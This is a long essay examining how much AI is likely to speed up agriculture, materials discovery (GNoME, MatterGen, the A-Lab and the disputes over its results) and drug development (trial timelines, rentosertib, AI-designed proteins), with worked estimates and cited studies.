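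If she mainly lacked knowledge, advice alone should close much of that gap. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019), in *Realizing the potential of digital development*, combined trials of farm advice by mobile phone in Africa and India and found that it raised yields by about 4 percent. In Kenya, the charity One Acre Fund offers training together with seed and fertiliser on credit, delivered close to the farm. Deutschmann and colleagues (2019), in *Can Smallholder Extension Transform African Agriculture?*, found that this package raised maize harvests by roughly a quarter. Applied to the same farmer, the figures look like this:

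| | Extra maize, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|
| Advice by phone | 0.07 |
| Training, credit, seed and fertiliser together | 0.4 |
| Reaching 80% of potential | 4.7 |

These trials took place in different areas, so the comparison is rough. An AI that could examine a photograph of a sick plant and answer questions in the farmer's language might also be several times as effective as a standard text message. But even five times the effect would add only about a third of a tonne. Farmers in the region use roughly 20 kilograms of fertiliser nutrients per hectare, against a world average of more than 100. An app that recommends using more would do little for those who can't afford it.

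Money also matters after the harvest. Kenyan farmers often sell maize when it is cheapest and buy some back months later at a much higher price. Many sell then because they need cash straight away, for school fees among other things, so good advice alone would not solve their problem. In *Sell Low and Buy High*, Burke, Bergquist and Miguel (2019) offered farmers loans at harvest time so they could store their grain and sell it later. The farmers earned a return of 29 percent on the loans.

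How much of the harvest people get to eat depends on storage and roads. The FAO estimates that the world loses about 13 percent of its food between harvest and the shop, and sub-Saharan Africa about a fifth. Software can plan a lorry's route or warn that a cold store is getting too warm, but a village with no cold store and a road that floods every year needs a cold store and a better road before that software can help.

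The worst hunger often has little to do with farming methods. According to the *Global Report on Food Crises 2025*, about 295 million people in 53 countries and territories faced acute hunger in 2024, and conflict was the main cause for about 140 million of them. In Sudan, where famine followed the outbreak of war, about 25 million people, half the population, were short of food. Many were farmers who knew how to grow sorghum but had fled their fields.

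## Discovering new materials and getting them into products

Some people expect materials to be among the first physical industries that AI speeds up, because lab experiments are often quick and easy to run. A chemist can mix two powders in the morning, heat them in a furnace and often know by the next day what they made, whereas a wheat breeder gets one harvest a year. The chemist can also run several furnaces at once and rarely needs a permit to make a few grams of a new compound. Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's creators, thinks AI should go from mathematics to the laboratory next, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026).

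But a new material is of little use until it is in a product people can buy, and getting it there has usually taken far longer than discovering it.

### From a few grams to a factory

Lithium cobalt oxide was the positive electrode, or cathode, in the first lithium-ion batteries. Chemists had made it by 1958 for reasons unrelated to batteries. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford showed that lithium could move in and out of it at about four volts, far more than with earlier lithium cathodes. Five years later Akira Yoshino, a chemist at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, paired it with a carbon electrode, and in 1991 Sony began selling such batteries for consumer electronics. Tesla's first electric car, which ran on thousands of laptop-style cells, followed in 2008.

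The same stages apply to most new materials. The usual lengths here are rough, and qualification means the tests that buyers run before they trust a material in their own products:

| Stage | Usual length | Lithium cobalt oxide | Does AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict or choose a material | Days to years | Chosen as a cathode by 1980 | Yes, by a lot |
| Find a recipe and make a sample | Weeks to years | Done by 1958 | Partly |
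| Test it in a working device | 1–5 years | 1980–1985 | Partly |
| Scale up production | 2–6 years | 1985–1991 | A little |
| Qualification by buyers | Months to 10 years or more | Electronics by 1991, cars by 2008 | Hardly, so far |

Sony's battery came 11 years after Goodenough's result. If AI had cut the five years of device work to one and changed nothing else, the battery would have come after seven years, about 1.6 times as fast. A later cathode, lithium iron phosphate, was hardly quicker. Goodenough's group described it in 1997, power tools used it about nine years later, and it took until 2024 to reach nearly half of the electric car battery market. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, is leading a four-year, $10 million project to build an AI assistant. It hopes the assistant will greatly shorten such timelines, partly by testing hundreds of ideas in parallel.

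AI may have a better opportunity to shorten the 22 years before 1980, when the material already existed but nobody was looking for a cathode like it. Similarly, chemists had known magnesium diboride since the early 1950s, but nobody noticed until 2001 that it conducts electricity without resistance at 39 degrees above absolute zero, a record for a simple metallic compound. The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, write that most breakthroughs in their field come from exploring known compounds. An AI that checked every known compound for every known use could prevent such delays, and companies could start from a recipe that works.

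### How AI predicts that a crystal is stable

Most of the publicity has instead gone to new materials, especially crystals, which are solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Researchers usually check first whether a crystal would be stable. Any compound could in principle split into other compounds made of the same atoms, and it tends to do so if that lowers the total energy.

Suppose two elements, A and B, form a known compound AB with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom, counting the pure elements as zero. Somebody proposes A₃B. The same four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two spare atoms of A, at an average of −0.5 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.55, it is stable. If it has −0.45, it is 0.05 eV per atom too high and could lower its energy by splitting up. In general,

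distance from stability = energy of the crystal − lowest energy of any mixture of other materials with the same atoms

A crystal is stable if the result is zero or less. On a graph of energy against composition, the stable materials form the lower edge, which researchers call the convex hull.

Physicists calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. DFT takes too much computing to run on every possible crystal, so GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a neural network to estimate the energy first. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) started with about 69,000 known materials and produced more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals. In each round, the network selected promising candidates, the researchers checked them with DFT, and the results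 became training data for the next round. After six rounds, more than 80 percent of the selected candidates passed the DFT check, up from less than 6 percent at the start.

The search found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many contained the same elements in different proportions, like A₃B and AB, and could be unstable compared with each other. After the team checked for this, 381,000 remained. Together with older discoveries, that made 421,000 stable crystals, almost nine times the previous 48,000. Other scientists had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals, which is good evidence that the network can identify real ones, though 736 is only about 0.2 percent of the new total.

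### What "stable" leaves out

DFT describes matter at absolute zero, while chemists make many of these solids at around 1,000°C. At that temperature, atoms of two similar metals tend to swap places at random. If the two metals are equally common, random mixing lowers the free energy, which decides what forms in a furnace, by

kT ln 2

for every position they share, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C this comes to 0.076 eV. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, has terbium and samarium in separate, orderly positions. Two of its five atoms could mix, which would gain about 0.03 eV per atom. The orderly version would have to beat the mixed one by more than that, which is unlikely for two metals that are nearly the same size and have the same charge. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that the mixed version would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

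They also picked ten GNoME entries at random and found a known crystal of essentially the same type for each. About 11 percent of the whole list contains highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, which hardly any manufacturer could use. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, believable and useful all at once.

The list does contain unfamiliar combinations of elements. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 of GNoME's published crystals with the formulas of materials that chemists have reported since 1980. Only 3.6 percent had the same set of elements as a reported material, but 76.8 percent had a familiar ratio of atoms, such as one to one to three. GNoME's list also has a high share of crystals with many metals, where mixing is most likely. Among four-element compounds, *Bridging Theory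 and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found three or more metals in 23 percent of those that chemists have made and in 81 percent of the GNoME entries that the paper's own model predicted could be made.

Whether a material is classed as stable can also depend on the method of calculation. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, compared two versions of DFT on 139,541 GNoME materials, and about 13 percent were no longer classed as stable under the more elaborate version. The share ranged from 4 percent in one group of metal alloys to 31 percent in one group of oxides. A laboratory that works on those oxides should expect more false leads, although the comparison doesn't show which version is right.

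A material can be useful without being stable. Diamond is less stable than graphite, but it lasts because its atoms can't easily rearrange. Some chipmakers want a form of hafnium oxide that can store data, and it typically lies about 0.05 eV per atom above the most stable form, according to *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026). A strict stability filter would reject it. A crystal that passes the filter may still be too brittle or expensive to use, or impossible to make.

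### Ordering a crystal with chosen properties

An engineer who wants a very stiff material needs more than a list of 421,000 stable ones. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with requested properties, much as image generators make pictures from descriptions. Its developers trained it on 607,683 crystals, scrambling each one step by step by moving the atoms, distorting the repeating cell and hiding which elements were where. The network learned to undo each step, so it can turn a random arrangement of atoms into a crystal. Further training on labelled examples steers the result towards a chosen stiffness or magnetic strength.

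In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used MatterGen to search for crystals as hard to compress as the stiffest solids. With a budget of 180 DFT calculations, MatterGen found 106 suitable new structures, compared with 40 from screening existing candidates. But the paper counts crystals as stable if they are no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, which is a looser definition than GNoME's. By that definition, 75 percent of MatterGen's crystals were stable, but only 3 percent were below the hull.

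The researchers then tried to make some of the materials. They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four stiffness targets, filtered them down to 75 and had experts choose four to make. They succeeded with one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Its target stiffness was 200 gigapascals, and their best estimate from measurements was 169, about 15 percent too low.

The crystallographer Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the sample was essentially a material that chemists first reported in 1971. That material was in MatterGen's training data. The original team had compared its candidates with more than 117,000 crystals with mixed atoms to avoid this mistake, but the comparison missed the match. The old material is stiffer, at 181 gigapascals. Chemists disagree about whether a slightly different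 ratio of tantalum to chromium counts as a new material, but finding this one did not require AI.

A single sample is weak evidence about MatterGen as a whole. It also generated more than 2,000 crystals that people had made but that were missing from its training data, so it has clearly learned something about real crystals. It is less clear whether it beats older methods. Szymanski and Bartel (2025) found in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* that swapping similar elements in known compounds produced new stable materials more reliably than generative AI did. The AI models were better at proposing new arrangements of atoms.

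### A laboratory that chooses its own experiments

Somebody still has to make the predicted crystals, and it is hard to calculate how. Heating a mixture of powders often produces unwanted compounds, and finding the right recipe can take weeks to years, according to Berkeley Lab's *New AI Modeling Approach Accelerates the Development of Advanced Materials*.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a loop in which the software reviews what it knows, selects an experiment and turns it into instructions for the machines, then uses the results to select the next one. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes solids from powders:

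1. Software selects a target that DFT predicts to be stable, or very nearly so, and safe to handle in air.
2. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of starting powders, and another model proposes a temperature.
3. Robots weigh and mix the powders, and a robotic arm puts them into one of four furnaces for about four hours.
4. After the sample cools, another arm takes it to be ground up and X-rayed.
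5. Neural networks compare the X-ray pattern with those of known and predicted crystals, and estimate how much of each the sample contains.
6. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, another algorithm looks at which unwanted compounds formed and proposes a recipe that avoids them.

In 2023 the A-Lab ran this way for 17 days and tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day. It made 36 of its 57 targets, according to the corrected count in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). Thirty of those came from the recipes based on published work, and the other six came from the last step of the loop. It failed on 17 targets, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. Staff then made two more by grinding the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. A target's stability, as predicted by DFT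 calculations, had no clear connection with whether the A-Lab made it.

At the same pace, one A-Lab would need about 311 years to try all 381,000 of GNoME's new crystals. But the experiments hardly depend on each other, so 311 such laboratories could do it in a year.

### Were the A-Lab's materials new?

The original paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 products the team had reported, including the two that people had reheated by hand, and concluded that none was a new material (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024). They judged that about two-thirds were probably known compounds in which the metals had mixed at random, a problem that also affects the GNoME list.

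This mistake is easy to make with an X-ray pattern. The main peaks depend on how far apart the layers of atoms are, and the pattern of an orderly crystal may differ from that of a mixed one only by a few faint extra peaks. If the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, even those peaks can be too weak to see. The critics found that the automatic analysis had accepted poor fits, and that known materials often explained the patterns better.

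Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in 2026, in *Author Correction*, that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's software, "not necessarily new to science". They checked the patterns again by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes. The other four were inconclusive, and they removed another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They no longer claim discovery, but they count a target as made even if its metals have partly mixed, so the two groups still disagree about what the robots produced. An independent computer check, reported in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, searched the main database of known crystals and found close matches for all 43 products in seconds, including two with the same composition.

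The A-Lab is therefore good evidence that robots can quickly find working recipes for materials, but it is no evidence that they can find new materials. The recipes may matter more to industry. Many of the failures happened because atoms moved too slowly through a solid. In August 2026, Berkeley Lab announced a model that predicts this movement, which earlier models of such reactions had left out. If it works for many materials, laboratories could skip much of the trial and error.

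### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several people behind these projects now run companies. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, is chief science officer of Radical AI in New York, which raised $55 million in July 2025. Fedus founded Periodic Labs the same year with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had worked on GNoME. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company's laboratory can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. That is an impressive rate of experiments, but buyers care about how many of those alloys are better than the ones they already use.

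The clearest case of AI leading to confirmed new materials is probably a pair of superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. Software picked out promising candidates, and physicists checked them by calculation. A team at Rice University then made two, both containing ruthenium and boron, and measurements confirmed the prediction, according to Aalto-yliopisto's *Tutkijat paljastivat ensi kertaa kaksi uutta suprajohdinta* (2026). The consortium behind the work hopes to find a superconductor that works at room temperature by 2033. These two work only within about 0.81 and 0.95 degrees of absolute zero, according to Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026). Magnesium diboride works at up to 39 degrees above absolute zero, so the new ones are useful mainly as a test of the method.

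General-purpose AI models can also search for materials. The San Francisco start-up Discovered Materials asked seven models from around mid-2026 to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would let chipmakers stack chips without overheating them. According to its *Material Discovery Bench*, all seven found candidates that passed the calculations, averaging between 1.3 and 4 per attempt. Only one candidate, from GPT-5.6 Sol, came with a plausible way to make it.

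In November 2026 the company offered $1 million in prizes for solving five open problems in materials science. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that the company had let leading models work on each problem for several days, and they made little progress. The company's co-founder Advaith Sridhar says such problems are hard even to state precisely, whereas a mathematical proof is either right or wrong. This difficulty may not hold the models back for long, given how fast they improved at mathematics in 2026. Sridhar expects to have an industrially useful material within a year.

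Self-driving laboratories have had more obvious success with liquids, which robots can measure out in tiny drops. In June 2026 OpenAI and the company Molecule.one reported that a model suggested adding a mild oxidant to a reaction that drug chemists often use. People approved the experiments, and robots ran 10,080 small reactions. The average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. Chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand and got better yields in 11. Laboratories that work with solids are catching up in at least one respect. The A-Lab could only use materials that survive in air, but *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a system for battery materials that don't.

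### The study that MIT disowned

For about six months, the best evidence that AI speeds up materials research in a real company seemed to be a paper posted in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described an American company that had supposedly given an AI tool to more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's summary, those with the tool found 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations.

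The supposed explanation was that the AI took over much of the work of thinking up ideas, leaving people to judge them. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. The scientists also enjoyed their work less. According to Futurism, that finding helped the paper get into the newspapers.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) includes a statement by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledges in a footnote. They had reported their concerns to the university and said that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT didn't publish the details of its review, but its statement removes the support for every finding, including the three productivity figures and the claims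 about top scientists and unhappy researchers.

People still cite the disowned paper's numbers. In January 2026, Rock-Torcivia quoted a consultancy's claim that researchers with AI make 44 percent more material discoveries, the same figure the paper reported. The source of that figure is worth checking wherever it appears.

Newer evidence is much less direct. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But this may be because ambitious scientists take up AI sooner, and the number of papers is a poor measure of how many new materials reach products. The disowned study addressed the right question, whether more candidates lead to more products. A company could answer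 it fairly easily by giving the tool to a random half of its teams.

### From grams to tonnes

The A-Lab makes a few grams at a time. An electric car's battery contains roughly 100 kilograms of cathode material, so 100,000 cars a year need 10,000 tonnes. That is a billion times as much as a ten-gram sample, and a recipe that works in a crucible often fails in a large kiln.

Heat is one reason, because the time it takes to soak through a powder rises with the square of the depth. If a layer one centimetre deep takes ten minutes to heat through, one ten centimetres deep takes about 17 hours. By then the outside may have reacted too far while the middle has barely started. Engineers can use thinner layers or stir the powder, but either change can alter the size of the grains and therefore the battery's performance.

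Purity is another obstacle. The A-Lab counts a target as made if it is the largest part of the sample, but a battery maker worries about metal specks at a few parts per million, because a single speck can cause a short circuit. AI can help by modelling the kiln and spotting problems in sensor data, and it may eventually learn some of the unwritten tricks of plant operators. But the company still has to order equipment, build the line and run trial batches, using each batch to work out what to fix in the next.

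### Which products can change quickly?

Some buyers can try a new material almost as easily as a farmer tries new seed, and others can't. These times are rough estimates that start when a material works in the laboratory:

| Use | What the buyer needs to know | Years to first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Coatings, sports equipment | Whether it lasts a few seasons | 1–3 |
| Catalyst for an existing chemical plant | Whether it keeps working for months | 2–5 |
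| Car batteries | How it ages, and whether it can catch fire | 5–10 |
| Computer chips | Whether it contaminates the factory or fails in use | 5–10 |
| Aircraft parts | How every batch behaves under years of stress | 7–20 |
| Nuclear reactor cores | What years of radiation do to it | 15–25 |

Materials spread fastest when they fit existing machines and product designs. A chemical company can replace a catalyst at its next planned shutdown and go back to the old one if the new one performs poorly. Trying a new wing material in service is riskier, because a wing that cracks in flight could cause a crash before the airline can replace it.

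Aircraft makers need so many tests partly because of statistics. To be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of parts are stronger than the weakest sample tested, an engineer needs 299 samples if she makes no assumptions about how strength varies. The samples should come from several production batches, so the tests can't finish until somebody has built a production line. Good software can still help. The American company QuesTek designed a steel called Ferrium M54 largely by computer, and it took about seven years to go from the start of design to a flying part, the landing hook of a US Navy training jet.

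A rough calculation shows how much the use matters. Suppose AI makes the choice of material instant, cuts the search for a recipe by nine-tenths, halves device testing, shortens scale-up by a third and leaves qualification alone:

| Stage, in years | Car battery now | With AI | Coating now | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Testing in a device | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
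| Scale-up | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Qualification | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10 | 6.1 | 3 | 0.75 |

The coating arrives four times as fast, but the battery only 1.6 times as fast. So discovering materials and using them in products that are easy to replace are among the first things to speed up. Most of the uses that people get excited about, such as batteries, aircraft and reactors, probably aren't, unless testing also gets shorter.

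### Can accelerated tests replace the wait?

Engineers have long shortened ageing tests with heat. Many of the chemical reactions that wear a material out go faster at higher temperatures, by a factor of

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where the temperatures are in kelvin and E, the activation energy, measures how strongly the reaction depends on heat. This works well for chips. With a typical E of 0.7 eV, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C, so the industry's standard test of 1,000 hours stands for nearly nine years of use.

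Batteries are harder to test this way. With an E of 0.5 eV, a cell at 55°C ages about six times as fast as at 25°C, so a ten-year test takes 20 months. But nobody knows E precisely for a new material. If it is 0.4 eV, those 20 months represent only seven years of aging at 25°C, and if it is 0.6 eV, they represent 14. More heat would shorten the test, but well above 60°C the salt in an ordinary battery's liquid starts to break down, so the cell would fail in a way that rarely happens in a car.

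Simulating every atom won't replace the wait either. Such simulations advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating ten years would take about 3 × 10²³ steps, and a computer running a million steps a second would need ten billion years to finish. Neural networks trained on data such as GNoME's need much less computation per step than DFT, but still far too much to simulate ten years. Researchers have to use simplified models of ageing instead, and they need real aged samples to check those models.

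A more promising approach is to learn the early signs of failure. For *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019), Severson, Attia and colleagues charged and discharged 124 commercial battery cells until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Their model predicted a cell's life from its first 100 cycles, with an error of about 9 percent. A year later, much the same group used early prediction to choose among 224 ways of fast-charging a battery in 16 days. Running every test to the end would have taken more than 500 days.

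That is a thirtyfold speed-up in a stage whose length people usually treat as fixed. But all of the cells had the same chemistry, and the model could detect early signs of failure only because the team had already worn out dozens of similar cells. It also predicted only wear from use, not the slow decay of a battery in a parked car. A company with a new cathode would first have to wear out its own cells to collect data, so the biggest savings would come with the second and third versions of a material.

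## Developing new medicines

A drug company has to give a new drug to a few volunteers, then to more, and wait each time to see what happens. It can't test patients to failure, as a battery maker can with a hundred cells to learn the early signs. Even so, Amodei expects some of the most dramatic gains from powerful AI to come in medicine. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

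Some of the possible gains are larger than a century of ordinary progress would bring. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen about 2 percent a year for decades, and he thinks a cut of 95 percent or more is possible. At 2 percent a year, death rates would fall 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100.

### Why Amodei expects biology to speed up

Amodei's main reason is his estimate that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He imagines AI doing the whole job of a biologist, including planning experiments and telling people or robots to run them.

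He points out that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the projects also began with little money or support. But their repeated success is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a scientist with one famous discovery gets more funding and better students for the next.

Amodei also argues that many discoveries could have come years sooner. His example is CRISPR, which scientists had known about in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. For most of that time, nobody knew what CRISPR did. Researchers first saw its repeated sequences in 1987. In 2005 they found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and in 2007 an experiment confirmed that CRISPR works as an immune system. The editing tool followed in 2012, and a cleverer reader of the literature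 might have saved much of those last five years. But researchers could not find the match with viruses until someone had sequenced enough viruses, so the earlier delay was partly due to a lack of data.

Still, AI could quite plausibly make such discoveries much more often. Patients benefit only when a discovery leads to a treatment that passes its trials, and how long that takes is well known.

### From a target to the pharmacy

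Most drugs attach to a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and change what it does. Chemists look for a molecule that attaches to the target, improve it and test it in animals. Three phases of human trials follow. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and phase 3 tests it on 300 to 3,000.

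In *How to improve R&D productivity*, Paul and colleagues (2010) used data from large drug companies to estimate what each stage takes. The last column includes the money spent on drugs that failed:

| Stage | Years | Share that pass | Cost per attempt, $ million | Cost per approved drug, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and improve a molecule | 4.5 | 51% | 13.5 | 219 |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1 | 69% | 5 | 62 |
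| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | 15 | 128 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | 40 | 185 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | 150 | 235 |
| Application and review | 1.5 | 91% | 40 | 44 |
| Total | 13.5 | | | 873 |

The table leaves out the research that identifies the target, which can take decades. About 12 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 are approved.

Other estimates of that share vary. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives 7.9 percent, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development and a cost per drug of $879 million to $2.6 billion. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, analysed 406,038 trial records and got 13.8 percent. Their figure is higher partly because they assume that a drug seen in phase 3 passed phase 2, even if nobody recorded it. Their estimates varied by disease, from 3.4 percent for cancer drugs to 33.4 percent for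 vaccines against infections.

### Instant discovery or fewer failures?

Suppose AI made everything before phase 1 instant and free. Each drug would arrive five and a half years sooner and cost about a third less, but 88 out of 100 would still fail. Now suppose discovery stays as it is and twice as many drugs pass phase 2, because researchers choose better targets:

| | Years to approval | Approved per 100 drugs entering trials | Cost per approved drug, $ million |
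|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 13.5 | 12 | 873 |
| Instant, free discovery | 8 | 12 | 592 |
| Phase 2 pass rate doubled | 13.5 | 23 | 576 |

Doubling one pass rate saves slightly more money than making all of discovery free. It also produces twice as many medicines from the same number of trials, which matters because patients willing to join trials are scarce and a failed drug uses as many of them as a successful one.

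Instant discovery has an advantage in the short run. If a company starts from nothing and later puts 100 drugs a year into trials, its first approvals come after 8 years with instant discovery, compared with 13.5 years if AI only improves the choice of targets. Better target choice catches up after 19 years, and after 30 years it has produced about 386 medicines, compared with 257 from instant discovery. An industry that already has thousands of drugs waiting for phase 2 would benefit much sooner from knowing which ones to drop.

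The eight years of trials and review are the bigger problem for Amodei's forecast. If they stay at eight years, a decade allows time for one round of new drugs, and researchers can't use what they learn from it to design a second. Amodei thinks a good drug could take about a year from start to finish, which would allow ten rounds.

### Proteins designed by a language model

AI has made the clearest progress in the earliest stage of drug development. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins using only reasoning and code, a task previously done by specialised biology models. The laboratory Onava tested 322 small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five targets, and 35 (10.9 percent) did. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 18 of them attached to IL-17A, which is involved in inflammation,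 but only one attached to TrkA, which is involved in pain.

GPT-6.2 designed the shapes. A specialised model then worked out which chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, would fold into each shape, and other models helped choose which designs to make. The 11 percent is therefore a result for several models working together. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had higher success rates in its original study, although those rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that predicting a protein's complete structure is still a clear weakness.

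Some scientists suspect that the models partly repeat proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI's best evidence against this is that the model proposed two protein chains, differing in 44 places, for the same new shape, and both seemed to attach.

A general model that can do this at all is impressive, and an 11 percent success rate is high enough to be useful, since a laboratory can test hundreds of proteins in a few weeks. But besides attaching to its target, a drug has to change what the target does, reach the right tissue and last long enough in the body without provoking the immune system. Drug companies already sell antibodies against at least three of the five targets, so the experiment tested how well AI makes molecules for known targets.

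### Rentosertib, the first full test

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI software to pick a protein called TNIK as the drug's target, and a generative model to design a molecule that blocks it. Going from finding the target to choosing the molecule took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* says the company now needs 13 months on average, compared with two and a half to four years in the rest of the industry.

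*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, a small, early version of phase 2. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to take 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, 60 milligrams once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6).

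That is a difference of about 119 millilitres, which would matter a great deal to a patient if it lasted. But each group had only about 18 people. Combining the two intervals gives a range for the difference of roughly −10 to +250 millilitres, which narrowly includes zero, so chance could explain it. Choosing the best of three doses after seeing the results also tends to make a drug look more effective than it is.

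The phase 3 trial should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken the drug. About 320 people at 47 Chinese hospitals will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after the trial began if all goes well, and the trial registry lists October 2029 for the main results. Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021. On Xu's schedule, rentosertib would reach patients about 11 years after the company found its target, near the fast end of the usual 10 to 15 years. AI saved perhaps one or two years, and the trials have taken as long as usual.

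### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by November 2026. The most advanced ones differ in how much they owe to AI:

| Drug | Disease | Stage | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA decision due early 2027 | Helped choose among more than 13,000 compounds |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Lung fibrosis | Phase 3 since September 2026 | Found the target and designed the molecule |
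| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Phase 3 since January 2026 | Improved an antibody |

In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Journalists may soon call it the first approved AI drug, but the research head of Nimbus, which discovered it, rejects that label. Nimbus relied heavily on physics simulations and chose a target that other companies already knew.

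Totals are unreliable because people disagree about what counts as an AI drug. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a count of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023, mostly in the first two phases. Live in the Future repeats a newer figure, from a blog, of more than 173 programmes in early 2026.

The best-known analysis of success rates is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of 24 molecules that had finished phase 1, 21 had passed, well above the usual rate of about half. In phase 2, 4 out of 10 had passed, which is typical, but with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

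*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the pattern by what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target helps patients, and even a perfectly designed molecule fails if it is aimed at the wrong protein. Many of these drugs also had well-understood targets, which makes unexpected problems in phase 1 less likely with or without AI.

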